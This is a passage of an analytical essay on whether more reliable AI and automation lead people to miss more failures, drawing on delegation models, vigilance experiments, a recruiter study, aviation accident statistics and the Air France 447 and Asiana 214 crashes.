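People can also respond to a better AI by handing over tasks they used to do themselves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. Its formula for the value of a check is a more detailed version of the threshold rule. It multiplies the AI's failure rate by the chance of spotting an error and by the net benefit of redoing the task, then subtracts the effort of checking. The net benefit accounts for the effort of redoing the task and the chance that the worker also gets it wrong.

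In this model the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks delegated, so it is best to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny improvement in the AI can switch the worker from one to the other. In the paper's illustrative setting, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and a success is worth 14 units more than a failure. Suppose a worker spends 1.5 units of effort doing the task by hand and is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. If the AI succeeds 64% of the time, delegating loses the worker 1.54 units through extra failures, slightly more than the effort saved, so the worker carries on by hand. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating loses only 1.40 units, so the worker delegates everything. The one-point improvement in the AI therefore lowers the share of tasks done correctly from 75% to 65%.

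The worker in this example has no false beliefs and comes out slightly ahead, but the institution that employs the worker loses out, because a success is worth 26 units to it and it bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. The harm comes from this difference in stakes, as it does when other people bear the losses from failures. If the worker and the institution had the same stakes, access to the AI could not make the institution worse off.

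How sudden the change is depends on the assumption that every delegated task brings the same benefit. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster as a worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the change is more gradual. Even then, some workers do worse work with AI than without it.

They also consider paying workers for checking, where the institution can observe it. More workers then check what they delegate, and AI lowers the quality of their work less often. This avoids the need for seeded failures, but it would also reward inattentive checking, like that of Bainbridge's plant operators, who wrote down their instrument readings without noticing what they were.

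Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using the records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without an AI. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI. The AI alone matched them in 14. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. The clinician appears to have given up a little accuracy to save a lot of time, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues do not offer the example as a test of their theory.

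### When people misjudge the AI

The examples so far assume that people know how often the AI fails. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Anyan Qi and Mengxin Wang, compares workers who know this with workers who don't. A worker who judges the AI correctly, and divides limited hours between new projects and reviews as in the earlier example, never completes fewer projects successfully when the AI improves. If the worker underrates the AI, an improvement still doesn't reduce output, but it helps less. If the worker overrates the AI by more than a certain factor, a better AI leads to fewer successes within some range, and output can fall below what the worker would achieve without AI.

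Suppose setting up a project takes an hour and an hour of review corrects about 63% of failures. The results for 100 hours of work are as follows.

| AI and worker | Projects | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributes nothing | 47 | 32 | 15 |
| AI fails 80% of the time, worker knows this | 55 | 36 | 20 |
| AI fails 80% of the time, worker believes 50% | 100 | 20 | 80 |

(The second row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) The worker who thinks the AI fails half the time sees no point in reviewing and starts as many projects as possible. Most of them fail. If the AI later improves enough, the worker's mistake matters less, and output recovers.

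The paper measures output, so its reassuring result about workers who judge the AI correctly is weak evidence about safety. In the table, the worker who knows the AI's true failure rate completes four more projects successfully with the AI than without it, but also has five more failures, which may outweigh the gains if failures do damage.

People may not overrate AI. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators of hundreds of radiologists. The AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who could use it did about as well on average as those who couldn't, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues also found that their fact-checkers responded too little to the AI, mostly because they were overconfident about their own information.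 But people can give an AI's answer too little weight and still put less effort into checking it, as the fact-checkers did when its predictions were confident.

People are more likely to overrate an agent when its failures are rare and they judge it by their own experience. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004) compared people who read a description of a gamble's odds with people who learned the odds by sampling its outcomes. Those who read the description chose as though rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, while those who sampled chose as though rare outcomes were less likely, partly because a small sample often contains none.

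The same would happen to people who use a reliable agent. Suppose it fails once in 5,000 actions. In the opening example, a $1 check then saves $1.80 and is worth making. After 2,000 actions, about two-thirds of users will not have had a single failure. If they go by their own experience, they will conclude that checking is a waste of time, even if they bear the whole loss themselves. The remaining third will have had at least one failure. If they noticed it, they will tend to think the agent is less reliable than it is, because one failure in 2,000 actions suggests a failure rate two and a half times the true one.

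## Do people miss more failures when automation is more reliable?

In several laboratory experiments, people missed a larger share of failures when the machine was more reliable, but in others reliability made little difference. Where researchers report miss rates at different levels of reliability, people usually still missed fewer failures overall with the more reliable machine, because the failure rate fell by a larger factor than the miss rate rose.

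Much of this research uses a flight simulation called the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. A participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on target while pumping fuel between tanks and watching four engine gauges. An automatic system also monitors the gauges but fails to detect some malfunctions, and the participant has ten seconds to spot each of these. The failure rate p is the share of malfunctions that the automation fails to detect, and the miss rate m is the share of those that the participant also fails to detect.

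### Constant and varying reliability

An early experiment found little sign of complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people monitor a simulated air traffic display for two hours, some of them with a computer aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft and failed twice. Overall, the people with the aid detected conflicts about as well as those without it. But the participants had no other task, and later work suggests that having only one task makes a large difference.

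*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people each worked on the flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first experiment in more detail. For some of the 24 participants, the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5%), and for others it caught nine (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers warned everyone that the automation was not completely reliable, but also told them to concentrate on the other two tasks.

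The researchers expected it to matter whether the automation's reliability stayed constant. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who keep meeting something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop questioning it. The groups started out about equally good at detecting failures, but within about 20 minutes, as expected, the people whose automation had constant reliability were doing much worse. The figures usually quoted from the published study are 82% of failures detected under varying reliability and 33% under constant reliability.

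In the best-known experiment on automation complacency, people whose automation caught a constant 87.5% of malfunctions did not do significantly worse than people whose automation caught a constant 56.25%, which surprised the researchers. The experiment therefore does not directly support the claim that people miss a larger share of failures as automation becomes more reliable. It is also only weak evidence against the claim, because it had just 24 participants across four conditions.

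If people in both constant groups missed about 67% of failures, the totals come out roughly as follows.

| Automation | Failure rate | Miss rate | Uncaught, as a share of all malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 56.25% reliable | 44% | 67% | 29% |
| Constant, 87.5% reliable | 12.5% | 67% | 8% |
| Alternating, 72% reliable on average | 28% | 18% | 5% |

The more reliable of the two constant machines leaves far fewer malfunctions uncaught than the other. The alternating machine leaves even fewer, although it fails 2.25 times as often as the constant 87.5% machine, because people miss a share of failures about 3.7 times as large on the constant machine. This calculation assumes that the 33% detection rate applies to the 87.5% group alone. The alternating and 87.5% machines also differ in both steadiness and reliability. Steadiness seems the likelier cause of the higher miss rate, since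 people monitored the steady 56.25% machine just as poorly.

For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. People who had worked with constant automation then detected more malfunctions than before, but never as many as people who had worked with the alternating kind. Parasuraman and colleagues inferred that complacency could be harmful after a total breakdown even if the automation had been 99% to 100% reliable, though they tested no automation above 87.5% reliability.

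When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), generalises this finding, concluding that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. This helps to explain Thackray and Touchstone's result. It also suggests that a programmer who reviews an agent's changes while doing other work is at greater risk of complacency than one who sets aside time to review them.

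### Do more failures go uncaught in total?

An experiment with four levels of reliability better tests how the miss rate changes. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, assigned 65 students to five groups. One group had no alarm, and each of the other four had a red warning light that flagged 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of malfunctions and never gave a false alarm. Each student worked for three ten-minute blocks, with 16 malfunctions in each. The researchers told the students with alarms not to rely on them fully, but did not say how reliable the alarms were.

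*Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, an earlier conference paper by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey on the same experiment, reports that the share of unflagged malfunctions the students found for themselves fell from 74.9% with the worst alarm to 51.3% with the best. Each group had 13 students, so the percentages can be converted back into counts.

| Alarm reliability | Malfunctions the alarm overlooked | Of these, students also missed | Miss rate | Uncaught, as a share of all 624 malfunctions |
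|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 195 | 49 | 25% | 7.9% |
| 75% | 156 | 46 | 29% | 7.4% |
| 87.5% | 78 | 33 | 42% | 5.3% |
| 93.75% | 39 | 19 | 49% | 3.0% |

From the worst alarm to the best, the failure rate falls by four-fifths and the miss rate nearly doubles, so uncaught failures drop from 49 to 19. The elasticity of the miss rate with respect to the failure rate averages about −0.4 over this range, and it would have to be below −1 for uncaught failures to rise as the alarm improves.

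If the same trend continued, by the time the alarm overlooked only about 1% of malfunctions, students would miss all of those too. Even then, only a third as many malfunctions would go uncaught as with the best alarm in the experiment. This extrapolates from four data points, and the trend could break if attention dropped more sharply beyond the tested range.

The journal article reports the combined detection rate of the student and the alarm. Students with no alarm detected 73.2% of all malfunctions. With an alarm, the rate rose steadily from 90.7% for the group with the worst alarm to 95.8% for the group with the best. These figures imply slightly more uncaught malfunctions than the table does, presumably because students sometimes failed to identify and reset the right gauge even after the light came on.

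The differences between the four alarm groups were not statistically significant, either in the share of unflagged malfunctions that the students found or in the combined result. The miss rate for the group with the best alarm is based on 39 events, three for each student. The data are therefore consistent with either a real decline in vigilance or a miss rate that hardly depends on reliability. In both cases, the better alarm would leave fewer malfunctions uncaught.

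The eye-tracking results are better evidence that people adjust to reliability. Students with the two best alarms spent less time looking at the gauges than those with the two worst. Students with the worst alarm looked at the gauges more and more as the session went on, much as students without an alarm did. Both patterns appeared only while the warning light was off. Once it came on, students in every group turned to the gauges.

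Students with better alarms looked at the gauges less, but not because they overestimated the alarms. On average they rated the 87.5% alarm as 80% reliable and the 93.75% alarm as 87% reliable. Watching the gauges more closely would also have taken attention from their other tasks. The group with the worst alarm began with the most accurate tracking but got worse as students shifted their attention to the gauges, while every other group's tracking improved. Some of the extra misses with a good alarm may therefore reflect a sensible division of attention.

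According to Onnasch and colleagues, a meta-analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon (2007) found that the joint performance of people and automation improved roughly linearly with the automation's reliability. People may have missed more of the events that a reliable system overlooked, but the person and system together still detected more events in total. This is the broadest laboratory evidence against the claim that reliability increases the number of uncaught failures.

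Wickens and Dixon also found that automation less than about 70% reliable was worse than none, with a confidence interval of 65% to 75%. Suppose someone working alone misses 10% of critical events. If an aid overlooks 40% of them and the person misses more than a quarter of those, more events will go uncaught than before. Introducing a poor aid can thus do more harm than improving a mediocre one. Onnasch and colleagues' results only partly support this, since an alarm that was 68.75% reliable still helped students detect more malfunctions, though with more effort.

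People who watch several systems at once may not adjust their monitoring to each one's reliability. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants divided their attention about equally among the three displays and detected failures at mostly the same rate on each. If people miss the same share of failures on each display, the 95% display leaves one-sixth as many uncaught as the 70% display. The researchers interpret the result as "system-wide trust", in which people form one level of trust for the whole set. The experiment can't show whether people would relax about all the displays if every one improved at once.

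Other researchers have found that higher reliability makes monitoring worse, but their abstracts don't include the rates needed to calculate a total. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people without pilot training at three levels of reliability and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. Half of the participants trained with the automation for 30 minutes and the other half for an hour.

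### When failures are very rare

The automation in these experiments fails far more often than any system a company would want to leave unattended. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) came closer to realistic conditions. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Onnasch and colleagues report that each participant completed three sessions of about 100 minutes, with automation that was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable the automation was, the fewer of its failures participants detected and the longer they took to respond.

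Total uncaught failures very likely fell in Bailey and Scerbo's experiment, even though monitoring got worse. We can infer this without the exact miss rates. As reliability rose from 87% to 99.7%, the failure rate fell from 13% to 0.3%, a factor of about 43. Even if people missed every failure of the 99.7% system, its total uncaught failures would be higher only if people had missed fewer than 2.3% of the 87% system's failures. The students in Onnasch and colleagues' experiment missed 42% at a similar level of reliability.

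Nathan Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same two studies. Bailey also reports that people got worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they became more used to them. Demanding monitoring tasks made the decline worse, and people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. Onnasch and colleagues, however, summarise the published paper as finding no effect of time on task. If monitoring does deteriorate with experience, half-hour laboratory sessions will understate the problem.

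Some experiments include only one or two failures. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested how well people monitored an automated system for a single failure, and Onnasch and colleagues include the results among those showing that people monitor highly reliable systems less well. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, overlooking one target and giving one false alarm. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the overlooked target, while 67% identified the false alarm.

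A miss rate of 66% is high, but the experiment didn't test a less reliable system for comparison. If people missed only 10% of a less reliable system's failures, just as many failures would go uncaught if that system failed 6.6 times as often. The number of uncaught failures depends on how often a system fails as well as on the share people miss, so a high miss rate with near-perfect automation doesn't show that people would be safer with a less reliable system.

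In both of these experiments by Foroughi and colleagues, people were better at noticing the automation's false alarms than its omissions. In the 2019 experiment, they missed omissions about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. This is probably because an omission, unlike a false alarm, puts nothing on the screen for people to check. A person supervising an AI agent may similarly notice a strange action more easily than a necessary step the agent left out.

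In the 2023 experiment, trust in the automation increased among people who did not detect the failures and decreased among people who did. If trust reduces monitoring, as Bailey's results suggest, people who miss one failure become more likely to miss the next. Catching a failure gives people a reason to be careful, but they have few chances to catch one when failures are rare, and many of the people who most need to be more careful will miss the failures that occur.

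People's expectations of reliability also affect whether they notice failures, apart from their experience with the automation. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden and colleagues gave people a simulated air traffic task with automation that failed only once, and used instructions to change how reliable they expected it to be. People were more likely to detect the failure if it came when they expected lower reliability. This suggests that developers of an agent with known weak spots could help users catch failures by telling them when to expect trouble, without making the agent fail more often.

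Research on visual search has found a similar effect of rarity without automation. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in cluttered images and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. In 1,000 images, that would be 35, 16 and 3 missed targets. The miss rate rises more than fourfold as targets become 50 times rarer, an average elasticity of just under −0.4. This is close to the figure from Onnasch and colleagues' experiment, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the tasks and the range of frequencies are so different.

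### The recruiters who "fell asleep at the wheel"

An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua seems to show that people can make worse decisions with a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. He knew the applicants' actual ability from an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had AI recommendations that were right about 75% or about 85% of the time, and he told them how accurate theirs were. In his book *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that the recruiters with the better AI were lazier and more careless, and made worse decisions than those with the worse AI or none.

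In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins found a much smaller effect in the working paper. He calculated that the recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. He worked from a regression table and had to assume what kind of regression it was. If he is right, accuracy was about the same in all three groups and lowest without AI.

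Recruiters' total errors rose slightly, from 24.6% of decisions with the worse AI to 25.6% with the better one, even though the better AI made 10 percentage points fewer mistakes. But complacency cannot explain all of those errors. If the better AI was wrong in 15% of cases, recruiters who always followed it would have been wrong in only 15% of decisions. At least 10.6 of the 25.6 points must therefore have come from recruiters overruling the AI when it was right.

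The published figures do not separate these two kinds of error, so we can't tell whether p × m rose. It might have if recruiters caught many of the worse AI's mistakes but few of the better AI's. The clearest failure, though, is that people relied too little on the better AI, and Collins advises taking people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

Collins has further doubts about the main result. The paper highlights one measure of decision quality as planned in advance, which combined recruiters' decisions with their confidence. On that measure, recruiters with the worse AI did better, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and only with some additional controls. Recruiters with the better AI were also told that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the others were told that theirs had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording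 may have influenced people more than the difference between 75% and 85% accuracy. He doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the finding that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that their fact-checkers put in less effort, but this is only indirect evidence about the share of failures people miss, because a person may stop doing checks that would have caught nothing. To test the claim about AI assistants directly, researchers would need to give people agents that fail at different rates but have the same mixture of obvious and subtle faults.

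### What short laboratory sessions leave out

The most obvious gap is in the failure rates. In Onnasch and colleagues' experiment, a malfunction occurred 96 times an hour, and even the best alarm missed one every ten minutes. At that pace, an alarm that missed one malfunction in 1,000 would miss one about every ten hours. To measure how often people fail to notice such rare misses in a half-hour session, researchers would have to insert them artificially, and participants would then face one much earlier than usual. A half-hour session also can't reproduce the months of faultless service that Bainbridge thought would dull an operator's attention.

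Each student also had an alarm of fixed reliability. Comparing separate groups shows how people adapt to machines of different quality, but not whether they gradually stop checking a machine as it improves, as users of a coding agent might. People who remember a machine's earlier faults could stay alert for longer.

The students' inexperience is probably not the main problem with using them, since according to the 2010 review, experts become complacent as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. The effect of motivation is harder to assess. The students in Onnasch and colleagues' experiment took part to fulfil a course requirement, and when they missed a malfunction, the gauge reset itself after ten seconds. A person responsible for a live database has more to lose and may be more careful, but may also be tired when reviewing the agent's work at the end of a long day.

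The simulators also make every failure about equally hard to notice. A more reliable alarm misses fewer malfunctions, but the ones it misses are no harder for people to spot, which helps isolate the effect of attention. In real systems, people's miss rate could rise faster with reliability than it does in the laboratory, because developers may fix the obvious faults first and leave the subtler ones.

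Finally, because of the ten-second limit, someone who looks away at the wrong moment can miss a failure. Results from gauge-watching therefore apply more closely to someone who has to stop an agent while it is acting than to someone who approves its work before it takes effect.

### Reliability and the degree of automation

People who argue that better automation makes its failures worse often cite research on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the system does, rather than on its reliability. The best-known result of this research is the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this result, which comes from their own meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Those experiments compared different degrees of automation, such as a medical system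 that only draws attention to abnormal symptoms and one that also diagnoses the patient and chooses the treatment.

In the meta-analysis, people performed better and had a lower workload when a machine did more of the task, as long as it worked. When it failed, they performed worse than people whose machines did less, and they also knew less about what was going on. These problems seemed most likely to appear once the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. But the experiments varied how much of the work the machine did, not how often it failed. A high degree of automation may increase the miss rate at any given failure rate, but we can't tell from the meta-analysis whether a lower failure rate increases it too, or whether more failures go uncaught in total.

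Researchers also dispute whether the lumberjack effect occurs outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in 2018 that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and the researchers who conducted it accept this. In 2019 they reported their own study of trained operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed test procedures unaided or with a computerised system set to one of three increasing degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews handled a fault no worse and scored better on a measure of situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening in the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

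In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the fault was in a valve that did not close, while the computerised procedures kept working. A working aid would be expected to help people deal with a broken valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice, and the objection seems right on this point.

They also argue that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but operators needed to know what the readings currently were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether better routine performance comes with worse performance after a failure. With eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. Operators did report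 feeling more out of touch at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these ratings because measured performance showed no such effect.

These objections weaken the nuclear study as evidence against the lumberjack effect, but they don't show that the effect occurs in real workplaces. Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is still unclear how far the effect extends to complex settings. Neither side has evidence from varying how often the automation failed, so the dispute doesn't settle whether experienced operators miss a larger share of failures when their equipment fails less often.

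## Did flying become more dangerous as cockpits were automated?

Flying became much safer while airlines automated their cockpits, even though pilots often monitor automation poorly and lose some of the skills they need when it stops working. Accident rates help test the claims about uncaught failures and harm, because a fatal accident is a failure that the aircraft, the crew and everyone else involved in the flight did not stop. Studies of pilots help test the narrower claim that people catch a smaller share of failures.

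### The accident record

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) records 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures since 1959, almost all of them involving Western-built jets. Of those accidents, 31 happened in the ten years to 2025. The fatal accident rate in those years was 60% lower than in the decade before, and the number of fatal accidents fell by about half even though departures grew by 22%.

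The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), also counts propeller-driven turboprops, and reports eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Because one year's count is so small, it also gives five-year averages, which fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) groups jets into four generations by cockpit technology. The rates below are ten-year averages.

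| Generation | In service from | Main cockpit automation | Ten years ending | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | about 1981 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | about 2008 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 2025 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computerised flight controls that limit dangerous manoeuvres | 2025 | 0.04 |

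The first two rates come from earlier periods, when engines, airports and training were also different. The third and fourth generations make a fairer comparison because their rates cover the same ten years and both make many flights, about 14 million and 21 million respectively in 2025. But they are used for different kinds of flying. All three fatal accidents in Airbus's statistics for 2025 involved third-generation aircraft. One was an airliner that collided with an army helicopter, and the other two were cargo aircraft more than 30 years old. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of the fourth-generation flights.

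Neither manufacturer's statistics include Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the 2025 rate in Airbus's statistics from 0.09 to 0.11 per million flights.

The decline also began before modern cockpit automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Boeing's data show more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, eleven years before the first third-generation aircraft. Most of the absolute improvement since 1959 came in that first decade, but the later fall, from nearly five to about 0.1, was proportionally larger, at roughly fiftyfold.

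### What happens to pilots' skills

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, made up of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, examined how pilots use automation and reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) concluded that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and hesitate to intervene. More than 60% of the accident reports it reviewed identified a manual-handling error as a factor. Some pilots recovered wrongly from an unusual attitude, and others failed to watch their speed. Others did not take control properly after the autopilot or automatic throttle disconnected, sometimes because they hadn't realised it was off.

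The 60% figure does not show that these errors have become more common, since pilots of early jets made handling errors too. Almost every group the researchers interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skill, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines don't usually collect data on it.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation turned off. Only two said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Even so, most of the 16 could still control the aircraft well by hand.

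The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that normally alerts the crew. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was or prevent the consequences. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots didn't check the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the warning of an approaching stall, in which the wings lose lift. Half of the pilots set it off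 at least four times. Failures that the pilots noticed but mishandled still count as missed.

Casner and colleagues interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot and flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills only if they follow what the automation is doing.

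That explanation is plausible, but a single test of 16 pilots can't establish it, because some people may be more distractible in a simulator. The study also had no comparison group of pilots from less automated aircraft, so we can't tell how much of the weakness automation caused. The co-pilot worked for the researchers and did not point out problems that a real one would have.

Casner and Schooler later observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring (*Vigilance impossible*, 2015). Pilots missed things when other tasks interrupted them, so even a hardworking pilot could miss an event. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered, usually when it did little harm but sometimes when it led to misses. Their monitoring didn't get steadily worse with time, unlike monitoring in the laboratory vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited.

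### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its 2012 final report.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, and the captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. This made the readings unreliable, so the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the protection that normally prevents a stall.

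The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but the co-pilot kept pulling back for most of the descent. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not make sense of the situation either. The speed readings had been wrong for only about a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after he returned.

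Inattention does little to explain how this accident began. The crew noticed almost immediately that the autopilot had disconnected and that they had lost reliable speed readings. According to the BEA, they never recognised the stall. Neither co-pilot had been trained to deal with unreliable airspeed or to fly by hand at high altitude, so they may never have had the skill they lacked, rather than having lost it through disuse.

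The design made the stall harder to recognise. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to have caused the problem. The flight director also reappeared at times and displayed commands to raise the nose, which may have encouraged him to keep pulling back.

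Other crews had kept control after ice blocked their speed probes in cruise, so this failure did not usually lead to an accident. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose when the stall warning first went off. The Air France co-pilot's response was therefore unusual, though other pilots also had difficulty with false airspeed readings.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, in clear weather, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash the following year.

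The pilot flying was an experienced captain but new to the 777, and an instructor was supervising him. The airport's electronic guidance for the descent was out of service, so they were making a visual approach, and the aircraft was too high. The captain selected an autopilot mode, expecting the aircraft to descend, but it began to climb because the crew had set a higher target altitude in case they had to abandon the landing.

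He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, this also put the automatic throttle on hold, so it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed, though he believed it still did. At 500 feet the speed was close to the target of 137 knots, but it was falling, the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending too fast. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing at that point. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

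No component of the aircraft failed, so a count of equipment failures would have missed this case. The automatic throttle worked as designed, and the danger arose because the captain was mistaken about what it was doing.

Reduced monitoring explains more of this accident than of Air France 447, since a glance at the speed display would have revealed the problem in time. The NTSB blamed the crew for not monitoring airspeed adequately, which it linked to their fatigue, workload and reliance on the automation. Lack of skill also contributed, because the captain had too little training in visual approaches and his airline encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible. The complexity of the automatic systems was another factor, and Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training did not explain those systems well enough.

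Continuing the approach was an ordinary decision. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reports that, in data collected by trained observers riding in cockpits on normal airline flights, crews abandoned only 3% of approaches that were not properly stabilised. Another 87% ended in a landing within normal limits, and the rest in a safe landing that exceeded some limit. Pilots who continue such an approach are therefore nearly always rewarded for it, just as users of a reliable agent are usually rewarded for not checking.

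### Is complacency an explanation?

Calling the Asiana crew complacent may not add anything to the statement that they didn't watch their speed. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that defining "complacency" as overconfidence or self-satisfaction replaces one label with another without identifying a psychological mechanism. A claim of complacency is also hard to disprove. If the only evidence that a crew was complacent is that they missed something, their complacency cannot explain why they missed it.

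Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008. They defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts, arguing that researchers can measure them separately from performance and test predictions about them. Onnasch and colleagues' eye-tracking data are one such measure, because they show how often people looked at the gauges whether or not a malfunction occurred. Casner and colleagues likewise asked pilots about their thoughts before the instruments failed.

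The reply holds for experiments like these but is weaker for accident reports. Flight recorders do not show where pilots were looking or how closely they monitored the automation on their previous hundred flights, so we cannot tell from the accident record how many accidents complacency caused. The objection also matters in practice, because an investigator who looks no further than complacency may recommend that pilots try harder, whereas the Asiana accident gave reasons to change training, airline policy and the design of the automatic throttle.

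### Why accidents could fall anyway

The share of accidents that involve automation can rise while the total number of accidents falls. Suppose 100 accidents happen in one decade, 20 of them involving automation, and 20 happen in a later decade, 12 of them involving automation. The share has tripled from 20% to 60%, but accidents with and without automation involved have both become less common. Even if the number involving automation had risen from 20 to 25, flying would still be safer overall if other accidents fell by more than five.

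Some recent accidents were due to automation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, killing 346 people. That is nearly a third of the 1,115 deaths on board that Boeing counts for 2016–2025. Both crews were trying to counteract the software when they crashed, so automation can introduce new dangers even when pilots are not complacent.

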